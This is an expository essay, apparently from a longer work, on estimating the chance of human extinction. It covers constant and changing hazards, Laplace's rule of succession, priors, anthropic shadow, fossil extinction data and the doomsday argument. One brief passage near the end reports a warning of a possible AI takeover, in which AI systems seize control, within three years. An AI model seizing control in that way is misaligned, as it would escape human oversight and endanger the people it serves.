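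In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner find a similar effect on people's motivation. In their model, a family of constant size gives less weight to later benefits because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. With a constant extinction hazard M per period, the weight on a benefit t periods away is (1 − M)^t. A higher hazard therefore makes people more impatient and less willing to make long-term investments, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the hazard itself. If they are right, exaggerating the danger may not be a good way to get people to reduce it.

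Expected losses alone cannot settle every decision, because then anyone could stop any activity by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking less probable risks seriously when the possible catastrophe is greater, replies in part that we should consider who is raising the concern. It adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. A daily risk of one in a million is not tiny either, since it adds up to 3.6% over a century. The objection is stronger for a daily risk of one in a billion, which still means eight expected deaths a day but only a 0.004% chance of doom in a century.

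The value of acting also depends on how much anyone can reduce the hazard. A hazard of one in a million a day means 8,000 expected deaths a day, so a measure that reduces it by 1% prevents 80, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the measure's cost. None of this implies that doom will come today. The reason to reduce the risk comes from multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss, and it would be just as strong if today were only the second most likely day of doom.

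### A small number needs support

The comfort of a low hazard is no reason to assume one. Korb and Oliver, two critics of the doomsday argument, similarly argued that we can push back the expected date of extinction as far as we like by considering ever larger possible totals for the human population and treating them all as equally probable. Bostrom mocked this, replying that people who feared extinction during the Cuban missile crisis could then have reassured themselves by adding more hypotheses to the list. He thinks the only legitimate way to set a prior is to assess the actual threats. The assessment may be rough, but as *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out, we have to work with rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options.

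Even an honest calculation can produce a number that is too small, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument about its probability is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A reported risk of one in a billion is only P(X | A). Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. When the reported risk is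 already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, although a flaw could in principle mean that the true risk is lower.

The same correction applies to the daily hazard. Suppose we are 99.9% confident in an argument that the hazard is one in a billion, and think it would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument failed. The probability of doom today is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the argument's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Doom today is still extremely unlikely, but the expected number of deaths today rises from 8 to about 800. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second, independent argument, since both would then have to fail. If the second argument also supported one in a billion and had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the expected number of deaths would fall to about nine.

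## What follows when the daily chance is unknown

Suppose for now that the hazard is the same every day but unknown. Someone who gives 99.9% probability to a hazard of one in a billion and 0.1% to a hazard of 1 in 10,000 has no single value of p to put into p(1 − p)^(k − 1). They can instead calculate the probability that doom comes on day k for each possible hazard, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of that hazard.

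Today still comes first. Each possible hazard above zero makes today more likely than tomorrow, and tomorrow more likely than the day after, so the weighted average has to put the days in the same order. If E stands for the average over the prior,

P(doom on day k) − P(doom on day k + 1) = E[p^2 (1 − p)^(k − 1)]

which is positive unless we are certain that the hazard is zero. For today and tomorrow (k = 1), the difference is the average of p^2. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so uncertainty about the hazard can only widen today's lead. In the example above, today's lead is nearly a thousand times wider than it would be for a known hazard of the same average size, though it is still only about one in 100 billion.

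Today is therefore the most likely day of doom under any prior, but the prior determines how likely doom is today. That probability is E[p], the daily chance averaged over the prior. After some days of survival, it is the average over the posterior.

### How survival lowers the estimate

Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,000 planets have a 10% chance of doom each day, the other 500 have a 1% chance, and nobody knows which kind they live on. On day one, people should put the chance of doom that day at 5.5%. By the morning of day 31, about 21 of the dangerous planets and 370 of the safer ones remain. A survivor has about a 5% chance of living on a dangerous planet, and should put the chance of doom that day at 1.5%.

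No planet has become any safer. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) makes the same point about a radioactive isotope whose half-life we don't know. The longer an atom lasts, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting, although its physical properties stay the same. As Ord puts it, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Likewise, if humanity's daily risk is constant but unknown, a long history doesn't make humanity safer, but it is evidence that humanity was fairly safe all along.

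The estimate can never fall below the smallest hazard the prior allows, which is 1% for the planets. Ord shows that the estimate keeps falling towards zero only if the prior allows hazards as close to zero as we like.

Treating 5.5% as the known hazard gives the right chance of doom on day one, but far too low a chance of surviving into the distant future. At a known hazard of 5.5%, a planet would have a 0.35% chance of surviving 100 days. The true figure is 18%, because half the planets have a hazard of 1%, and more than a third of those survive that long.

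### Laplace's rule of succession

To get a number for humanity, we need a prior over all possible hazards. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest one, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The probability of surviving n days is then the average of (1 − p)^n over that range:

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1), with p running from 0 to 1

By the same formula, the probability of surviving n + 1 days is 1/(n + 2). If we divide this by 1/(n + 1), the probability of surviving n days, we find that people who have survived n days have a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of surviving one more. So their chance of doom on the next day is 1/(n + 2). This is *Laplace's rule of succession* for the case where the event has never happened.

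Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Counting 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, says that Laplace has perhaps been ridiculed more for this than for anything else. The ridicule is a little unfair, because Laplace went on to say that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise.

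*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, or 73 million days. The rule therefore puts the chance of doom today at about 1 in 73 million.

We can also ask about longer periods. The chance of surviving m more days, given n so far, is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is very close to n/(n + m) when n is large. Humanity would have a 99.95% chance of surviving the next century, a 50% chance of surviving another 200,000 years and a 10% chance of surviving another 1.8 million. The median future is as long as the past. (Gott's version of the doomsday argument arrives at the same median by a different route.)

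The mean number of future days is infinite. It equals the sum of the chances of surviving one more day, two more days and so on. For large m, the chance of surviving m more days shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, so the sum grows without limit. Far into the future, each doubling of how far ahead we look adds roughly another 140,000 years to the sum. Ord warns that such a mean depends entirely on durations far longer than any we have evidence about. If something unknown rules out the very longest futures, the mean becomes finite, while the median may hardly change.

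### When the prior matters

The uniform prior is implausible as a description of what anyone believed beforehand, because it gives humanity a 50% chance of perishing on its first day and only a 1 in 73 million chance of lasting as long as it has.

The prior also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. The first counts the decade as one trial and finds a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The second counts ten separate years and finds 11/21, or about 52%. Both applied the rule correctly, but they got different answers because being undecided about the chance of an earthquake in a decade is different from being undecided about the chance in a year. As the unit shrinks, the answer approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit, where the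 chance that T quiet years are followed by t more is T/(T + t). For a record as long as humanity's, the unit hardly matters, since counting in years or in days gives the same 0.05% risk for the next century.

A more flexible choice is the *Beta prior*, in which the plausibility of each hazard p is proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1), for two positive numbers a and b. The uniform prior is the case where both are 1. Surviving a day multiplies the plausibility of each hazard by 1 − p, which has the same effect as adding 1 to b. The average of a Beta distribution is a/(a + b), so after n days of survival

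P(doom on the next day) = a/(a + b + n)

We can think of a and b as counts of imaginary days with and without doom, made before we look at the real record. The table compares five priors.

| a | b | Chance of doom on day 1 | Chance after 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 73 million |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 7.3 billion |
| 1 | 999,999 | 1 in a million | 1 in 74 million |
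| 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1 | 199,999,999 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 273 million |

The daily chances under the first and third priors start half a million times apart and end nearly equal, because 73 million real days outweigh a million imaginary ones. The prior in the fourth row is concentrated much more tightly around one in a million. It contains 100 million imaginary days, so the real record moves it only a little. The last row starts from roughly the highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals, 1.8 per million species-years. The record makes only a modest difference there too, because humanity would probably have survived this long with a hazard that low.

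The prior in the second row carries almost no weight, yet its answer is a hundred times lower than Laplace's and will stay about a hundred times lower however long humanity survives. The difference comes from a, which controls how strongly the prior favours hazards close to zero. Each day without doom adds to b, but only an observed doom would add to a, and nobody would survive to record one. A long record therefore makes the initial value of b unimportant, but it never resolves a disagreement about a.

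Sevilla and Erdil run into this when they look for a prior that doesn't depend on the unit of time. The natural candidate is proportional to 1/p, which corresponds to a = 0. With no events on record, the chance of a future event is zero under this prior. They call this result absurd and avoid it by adding one "virtual success", which amounts to setting a = 1. They admit that this makes low rates artificially unlikely.

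### The possibility that doom never comes

A Beta prior allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero but gives zero probability to a hazard of exactly zero. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of surviving N days in total, given n so far, is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. So the rule never makes it probable that the sun will *always* rise, however many times it has risen. According to Zabell, when the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed this out in 1918, people saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability, and it helped to prompt the early work of Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch.

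The obvious fix is to give some probability to the hazard being exactly zero. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* suggests that even in Laplace's time, the hypothesis "the Sun always rises" deserved special weight. The LessWrong post *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* proposes a mixture that, by default, assigns 5% to a probability of exactly zero and 5% to a probability of exactly one.

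Today remains the most likely day of doom, but "never" can easily be more likely than today once it is included as a possible outcome. If each day has a probability of at most 1 in 73 million, "never" needs only slightly more than that to rank first. This ranking compares "never" with one day at a time, so someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance should rank it above every single day and still be 99.9999% sure that doom will come eventually.

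Survival also favours the zero-hazard hypothesis, under which survival was certain. Suppose that at the start of human history we give this hypothesis a probability of one in a million and spread the rest uniformly over all possible daily chances of doom, using Laplace's uniform prior. After 73 million days of survival, the odds are 73 to 1 in favour of zero hazard, and the chance of doom today is about 1 in 5.4 billion.

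This apparently impressive evidence for immortality mostly reflects how badly the uniform prior predicted the record. Survival so far can rule out large hazards, but a hazard of one in a billion a day would still give humanity a 93% chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. The record therefore favours a zero hazard over that one by a factor of only 1.08.

Giving "never" some weight is different from being certain of it. If we start with a probability of zero for every hazard above zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' theorem multiplies it by the likelihood. We would then have to ignore astronomers who had spotted a giant comet heading for Earth. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule reserves probabilities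 of 0 and 1 for statements that are false or true by logic alone. It also counts against Laplace's prior, which gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero, so no evidence could ever lead us to conclude that the hazard is zero.

### New dangers have short records

Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which is why the bounds on natural extinction leave them out. But the record can still help us judge modern risks that build on natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who claims natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions such as air travel have made them at least 14 times as dangerous.

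For a new danger, we can start a new count from the day it appeared and add its hazard to the natural one. But when the count is short, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and Laplace's prior gives poor estimates. If a danger is ten years old, Laplace's rule gives it an even chance of destroying humanity within the next ten. The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that, if we count in years, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, just after a second country got the bomb. It would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

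The post proposes replacing Laplace's rule, 1/(N + 2), with 1/(N + M + 2), where N is the number of quiet years and M reflects what we knew at the start. This corresponds to a Beta prior with a = 1 and b = M + 1. For nuclear war, the post suggests basing M on how often the two most powerful countries have fought all-out wars in the past. If M is 50, the chance in the first year is 1 in 52. After the 76 quiet years from 1950 to 2025, it is 1 in 128, against 1 in 78 under Laplace's rule, so the choice of M still matters. The choice of starting date matters too, and the post recommends averaging over several plausible dates.

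The daily chance of extinction is even harder to estimate from experience. Suppose one expert thinks a new technology is harmless and another thinks it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing doom each day, or about 31% over a century. Ten years without doom are certain if the first expert is right and 96% likely if the second is. The likelihood ratio is only 1.04, so a decade of safety should hardly change anyone's mind.

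I think the probability we assign to an unprecedented catastrophe can depend on more than the prior, because quiet years are not the only evidence. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit us, even though no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity. Estimating the probability is harder when experts disagree about how the catastrophe would happen, because they may then also disagree about which observations count as warnings.

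This also explains why many published estimates are so much higher than Laplace's 1 in 73 million. The Metaculus forecast of 1% by 2100 averages 1 in 2.7 million a day, about 27 times as high. Forecasters who accept the long record as a guide to natural risks must attribute nearly all of the 1% to new risks.

### Survivors always find a record of survival

A more philosophical objection applies even to asteroids and volcanoes. Nobody can look back and find that humanity has died out, so we were bound to find a record of survival whatever the hazard was. On this view, the record can't be evidence that the hazard is low.

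Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have killed them. Suppose that a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 planets like ours, 50 would have no eruption in a million years and 5 would survive one. Only 5 of the 55 surviving planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance is 1 in 2. Survivors who relied on that record would underestimate the chance by a factor of 5.5. For events that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had argued in an earlier paper that, if observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, Earth's survival for that long would not even let us reject with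 99% confidence the idea that catastrophes typically sterilise a cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out some of the evidence. Survivors do see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but the existence of any survivors is evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel.

We can check this with numbers. Suppose a species has lived through 11 such periods and finds one eruption in its past. Compare an eruption rate of 1/2 with a rate of 1/11:

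- Among species that survive, a single eruption is 3.9 times *more* likely if the rate is 1/2.
- Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times *less* likely if the rate is 1/2.

Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of 281/3.9, or about 72. We would get the same factor for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses with nobody's life at stake, so the observed frequency is still a fair guide to the rate.

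Whether people with a 200,000-year history exist depends on the hazard. At a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, only one species in a million would survive that long. The objection compares our history to the catch in Carter's mousetrap, but the two differ because somebody would have set that trap however many rats there were.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the objection more seriously and tested how much it could weaken their bounds. In one of their models, a single lucky step, which could come at any time, makes early humans capable of studying their own past. Even if that step is extremely improbable, the bound only loosens from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 12,000. If the hazard were really high, the few species that took the step before dying out would have taken it early, and would find a short history behind them.

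The bounds fail only if the ability to study the past could almost never appear early. In the extreme case, the ability always takes exactly 200,000 years to appear, so every species that gained it would find the same history and, on this analysis, learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

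Thomas thinks that no correction is needed even in the extreme case, and supports this by imagining a historian who has watched the Earth from the safety of Mars. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so it can clearly treat our survival as evidence of a low hazard. A human historian with the same records knows the same relevant facts, so should reach the same conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that this argument relies on a disputed view about what we can learn from our own existence.

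Evidence from other species avoids the dispute, because we would be here to study their fossils whether or not they had lasted. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years, and the median for species in the human lineage is about 620,000. Compared with these figures, our own 200,000 years do not appear exceptionally lucky.

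## What happens when the risk rises or falls

The results so far assume that the hazard is the same every day, whether or not anyone knows what it is. If tomorrow is more dangerous than today, the higher hazard makes doom tomorrow more likely, but the fact that humanity must first survive today makes it less likely.

### How fast the hazard has to rise

Let p be today's hazard and q tomorrow's. The probability of doom today is p, and the probability of doom tomorrow is (1 − p)q. Today is the more likely of the two if

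q < p / (1 − p)

If a planet's hazard is 10% today, doom is more likely tomorrow than today only if tomorrow's hazard exceeds 11.1%. If today's hazard is above 50%, tomorrow's would have to exceed 100%, so tomorrow cannot be the more likely day. But when today's hazard is small, a tiny relative rise is enough. If it is one in a million, a relative rise of just over one part in a million makes tomorrow more likely than today.

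Ordinary weekly routines could make a later day more likely than today to be the day of doom. Suppose laboratories run risky experiments only on weekdays, which makes the hazard 1% higher on those days. Then every Saturday, the most likely day of doom is the following Monday.

When the daily risk is small, there is little cause for alarm even if today is the most likely day of doom. At a constant risk of one in a million, the probability of doom is only one in a trillion higher today than tomorrow, so a tiny rise in tomorrow's risk can make tomorrow the more likely day. That hardly affects how worried anyone should be, since the probability of doom today is still one in a million.

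If the hazard rises each day by exactly as much as the condition allows, every day is as likely as today to be the day of doom. The hazard on day k is then p / (1 − (k − 1)p), the same pattern as when doom had to come within 30 days. If the hazard starts at one in a million, it takes about 1,370 years to double and reaches 1 on day one million.

The condition is neater in continuous time. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, S(t) the probability of surviving until then, and f(t) the date distribution, so that f(t) = h(t)S(t). The probability of survival falls at the rate at which doom arrives, so S′(t) = −h(t)S(t). Differentiating f with the product rule gives

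f′(t) = h′(t)S(t) + h(t)S′(t) = [h′(t) − h(t)^2] S(t)

Since S(t) is positive, the date distribution is falling when h′(t) < h(t)^2. Dividing both sides by h(t) shows that the hazard's proportional growth rate must be smaller than the hazard itself. A hazard of one in a million a day is about 0.037% a year, so the distribution is falling now only if the hazard is growing by less than that each year. At 1 in 10,000 a day, the limit is about 3.7% a year.

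This only compares today with the immediate future. Today is the most likely day of doom only if doom is more likely today than on any later day, and a day decades away may be much more dangerous than tomorrow.

### Two futures with a later peak

Consider a hazard that starts at 0.02% a year and grows continuously at 1% a year. Statisticians call this exponential pattern a *Gompertz* hazard, after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who used it to describe how adults' risk of death rises with age. The growth rate of 1% is 50 times the initial hazard, so the date distribution starts out rising. It peaks when the hazard has caught up with its own growth rate, at 1% a year. Writing h₀ for the initial hazard and g for the growth rate, this takes

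t = ln(g / h₀) / g = ln(50) / 0.01 ≈ 391 years

The most likely day is then about 19 times as likely as today, though its probability is still only about 1 in 97,000. Humanity has a 38% chance of surviving until the peak, and the median date of doom is a little earlier, at 357 years. The peak is more informative here than under a constant hazard, because the hundred years centred on it contain 36% of the probability, compared with 3.4% for the next hundred years.

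People who survive the first century will find the peak 291 years ahead, on the same date as before. That date stays fixed until humanity reaches it, whereas under a constant hazard the most likely date moves forward each day. If the hazard keeps growing at 1% a year after the peak, each new day is the most likely day of doom when it arrives, because the hazard now exceeds its growth rate.

The hazard can also jump. Suppose it is one in a million a day for the next 20 years, then 1 in 10,000 a day for a decade, then one in a million again. During the first 20 years, each day is less likely to be doomsday than the day before, just as under a constant hazard. But the most likely day is the first day of the dangerous decade, which is 99 times as likely as today. The last day of that decade is less likely than the first because humanity is less likely to survive until then, but it is still 69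 times as likely as today. The chance of doom during the decade is 30%.

Even if the decade were much less dangerous, its first day could still be more likely than today to be the day of doom. Humanity has a 99.3% chance of getting through the first 20 years, so a daily hazard just 1% higher than today's would be enough. If the decade is as dangerous as first assumed, it doesn't have to be likely either. With only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it comes, and a hazard that otherwise stays at one in a million, its first day is still slightly more likely than today to be the day of doom.

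If the daily risk is high today, a later day is much less able to overtake today as the most likely day of doom. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a day, humanity would have less than a 0.1% chance of surviving 20 years, so doom on any given day after that would be less likely than doom today, however severe the later danger.

### When the hazard falls

If the daily risk falls over time, today is still the most likely day of doom. Each later day is less likely both because it is less dangerous than today and because humanity has to survive long enough to reach it. The risk doesn't have to fall steadily. Today remains the most likely day as long as the risk never rises above its present level.

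A falling hazard can also give humanity a good chance of lasting forever. If the hazard starts at one in a million a day and shrinks by 1% a year, today is still the most likely day of doom, but the chance that doom ever comes is only about 3.6%.

Uncertainty about the size of a constant daily risk has a similar effect, because the estimated risk falls as humanity survives. But if people are also unsure whether the risk is about to grow, survival so far may not lower their estimates for later days enough to keep today the most likely day of doom.

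### What fossils show about constant extinction

No evidence could show that the hazard is constant to within one part in a million a day, but we can still ask whether extinction risk is roughly constant. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen studied how long genera (groups of closely related species) and families (groups of related genera) last in the fossil record. He plotted the proportion that survive to each age on a logarithmic scale. A constant hazard removes the same fraction of the survivors in every interval, so it gives a straight line. The line gets steeper if the risk rises with age and flattens if it falls.

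According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, Van Valen had wanted to show that the risk of extinction rises with age but found that it doesn't. Van Valen restated the result six years later in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, writing that it held for almost all the ecologically similar groups with available data. The probability of extinction differed between groups, but within each group it did not noticeably depend on age.

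In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober uses this finding against Gott, whose argument implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones. Sober concedes that Van Valen studied genera and families rather than species, and compared them only within larger groups. He concludes that we cannot work out how a species' age affects its prospects without looking at evidence.

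To explain how the age of a species could make no difference to its risk of extinction, Sober imagines bears whose survival depends on growing longer fur as the climate cools. Their risk may fall over time if their fur lengthens faster than the climate changes, but it rises if the climate changes faster and they lag further behind. Van Valen thought most species roughly keep pace, and called this the *Red Queen hypothesis*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

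Sober points out that individual organisms are different because their risk of death rises with age. If a 30-year-old has a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year and that risk grows by 9% a year, which is roughly realistic, the Gompertz formula puts the most likely time of death about 50 years ahead. So today is not the most likely day for a healthy young adult to die. Sober suggests that Broadway shows may follow the opposite pattern, in which shows that have already run for a long time tend to last longer.

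*Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) tests Van Valen's result on fossil mammal species, which deals with Sober's first caveat. The lines for the six largest orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates, are convincingly straight. But hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives, look like an exception, with a risk that rises with age. The data are few and uncertain, and Žliobaitė warns that researchers may have divided hominins into too many species. A more cautious classification reduces the difference from other mammals but does not remove it.

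Other studies find that younger groups are at greater risk. Nautilus reports that University of Zurich researchers modelled data from 20,000 shark and ray fossils and found that a species about four million years old was more vulnerable to extinction than one that had existed for 20 million. Young species may have smaller populations or live in fewer places. However, Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, considers it unclear whether young species generally have higher extinction rates.

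Even where older groups do survive better, they may not have become any safer. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) built a model in which each genus of sea creatures has a fixed "toughness" from the start. At each extinction event, the model removes as many genera as actually disappeared, selected by a combination of toughness and luck. This reproduces the better survival of old genera because the fragile ones tend to die out early, as happened with the planets with hazards of 10% and 1%. Allowing toughness to grow or decline with age did not measurably improve the model.

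Age may also affect extinction risk more in bad times. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* finds that age had no effect on insects' extinction risk in stable periods, but that the risk rose with age during a mass extinction. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* finds a similar difference between the dinosaurs' last ten million years, when they were in decline, and the period before.

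A more basic problem with using Van Valen's result to support a constant daily hazard is that it concerns age, not calendar dates. Van Valen found that a genus's age makes no difference to its risk of extinction, but whether today is the most likely day of doom depends on whether the hazard changes from one date to the next. An asteroid could raise the risk equally for young and old genera, leaving it independent of age. Van Valen's method treats all the members of a group as if they had originated at the same moment, which averages out calm and dangerous periods. Van Valen acknowledged that extinction rates vary over time. *Decline in extinction rates* describes how the average rate for genera and families appears to have fallen since the Cambrian period began about 540 million years ago, although mass extinctions interrupt the decline.

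The fossil record is also far too coarse to reveal the changes that matter here. In Van Valen's simulations, mixing two equally large groups barely bent the line when their extinction rates differed by a factor of less than about three. Yet much slower changes can matter for humanity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the genus *Homo* to derive a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year on the natural hazard. If the hazard equals that bound, steady growth that doubled it in less than about 600,000 years would move the peak away from today.

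For natural dangers, a constant hazard is a reasonable approximation for estimating the chance of doom over a century, because a small drift in the hazard hardly changes the result. It is much less reliable for identifying the most likely day of doom.

### Forecasts in which the risk changes

People who worry about human-made dangers rarely expect the risk to stay constant. One common view is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. New technologies have given us the means to destroy ourselves, but if we learn to manage them, we will reach a period of relative safety. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) models this as a high, constant risk for some number of centuries, followed by a permanent drop to a much lower one. The paper is about existential risk, which includes more than extinction, but its model treats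 every catastrophe as extinction. If the dangerous period has already begun, today is the most likely day of doom in this model, because the risk never rises above today's level.

The hypothesis matters to Thorstad because it affects how much reducing risk is worth. With a constant risk forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century of human life. (The same reasoning made removing today's hazard worth one day.) With a risk of 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that, the same cut is worth 16 centuries, because it gives humanity a better chance of reaching the safe period. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls to about a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the danger if it lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a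 year, the person will almost certainly die anyway.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. If new technology makes the present dangerous, even more powerful technology could make the future worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks their arguments lack detail. For example, greater unity between countries would give decision-makers a reason to care about everyone on Earth. But China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's population. For either government, acting on behalf of all humanity would make reducing the risk less than seven times as important as it is now, a much smaller increase than the hypothesis needs.

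Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for several centuries before this spending drives it towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who think the risk is high blame technology. Research meant to improve safety can also create dangers, since technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Thorstad does not assess the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to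 manage the risks.

If the risk rises and then falls, the most likely day of doom is probably in the future. It comes slightly before the most dangerous day, because on that day the hazard has stopped growing, so h′ < h^2 and the date distribution is already falling.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in lectures in November 2026, warned of a much nearer danger, a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. People might survive a takeover, in which AI systems seize control, and the warning gives no daily rate. In the daily averages from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, if AI progress is slow, an AI catastrophe, which need not cause extinction, is more likely on a typical day in the early 2030s than today.

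The demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, consider a slower danger, falling birth rates. They find that the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assume that it keeps falling by 7.5% every five years while death rates at each age stay the same. In their projection, the world's population falls from 8.1 billion in 2024 to 2.8 billion in 2124 and 17 million in 2224, and the last people die by 2394. But nobody under 65 is left by 2359, and Swanson and Tayman think it plausible that humanity would die out around then because care for the old would collapse.

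This projection assumes that a five-year trend continues for centuries. By 2124, the ratio of young children to adults would have to fall to about a fifth of what it is now. Swanson and Tayman think a recovery in birth rates is implausible, but their calculation allows for no uncertainty and gives no probabilities. Taken literally, it implies a daily risk of zero until the final years, which would make today one of the least likely days of doom.

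Even if the projection is very unlikely to be right, it can change which day is the most likely day of doom. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being right, spread evenly over the hundred years centred on 2359, and the risk from everything else is one in a million a day. Every day in that century is then slightly more likely to be the day of doom than today is.

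## How the prior decides what the doomsday argument concludes

The doomsday argument also raises the probability of an early end, but it starts from our birth rank of about 60 billion and needs no estimate of the hazard. To see how much its conclusion depends on the prior, we can consider just two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live.

### Two possible totals

Suppose that either 100 billion humans will ever live ("early doom") or 100 trillion will ("late doom"). The argument that Carter and Leslie developed then has four premises:

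1. One of these two totals is correct.
2. Before we consider our birth rank, each total has some prior probability.
3. We should reason as if someone had drawn us at random from all the humans who will ever live. If the total is N, our chance of having any particular rank from 1 to N is therefore 1/N.
4. Our birth rank is about 60 billion, which is possible on either total.

The third premise is a version of Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption*. If we grant it, the likelihood of our rank is 1 in 100 billion under early doom and 1 in 100 trillion under late doom. The first is 1,000 times the second, so we multiply the prior odds of early doom by 1,000.

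With equal priors, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of early doom, a probability of 99.9%. Schwarz presents this as the usual form of the argument in *Reasoning about doom*. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* uses the same two totals and finds that the chance of humanity colonising the galaxy drops from a half to about one in a thousand. The table gives the results for other priors. Its last column uses a total of 10^20 under late doom instead of 100 trillion.

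| Prior probability of early doom | Posterior, if late doom means 100 trillion | Posterior, if late doom means 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.999% |
| 5% | 98% | over 99.999% |
| 1% | 91% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 50% | over 99.999% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* also raises the probability of early doom from 5% to 98%, with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, because only the ratio between the totals matters. With a prior of 0.1%, the odds of early doom start at 1 to 999 and end up almost even. With a prior of one in a million, the argument makes early doom a thousand times more probable, but that is still only 0.1%, so someone with that prior can accept every premise and still think early doom is unlikely.

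This no longer works if the long future is much bigger. If 10^20 people would live in it, perhaps because humanity spreads through the galaxy, the likelihood ratio is a billion, and a prior of one in a million becomes a posterior of 99.9%. To end up at 0.1%, we would have to start at about one in a trillion. Whether a prior is "very small" therefore depends on the likelihood ratio. Oddly, if we learned that the galaxy could hold a million times more people than we had thought, we would have to become much more confident that humanity will end soon, even though no danger had grown.

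### Why the likelihood favours the present

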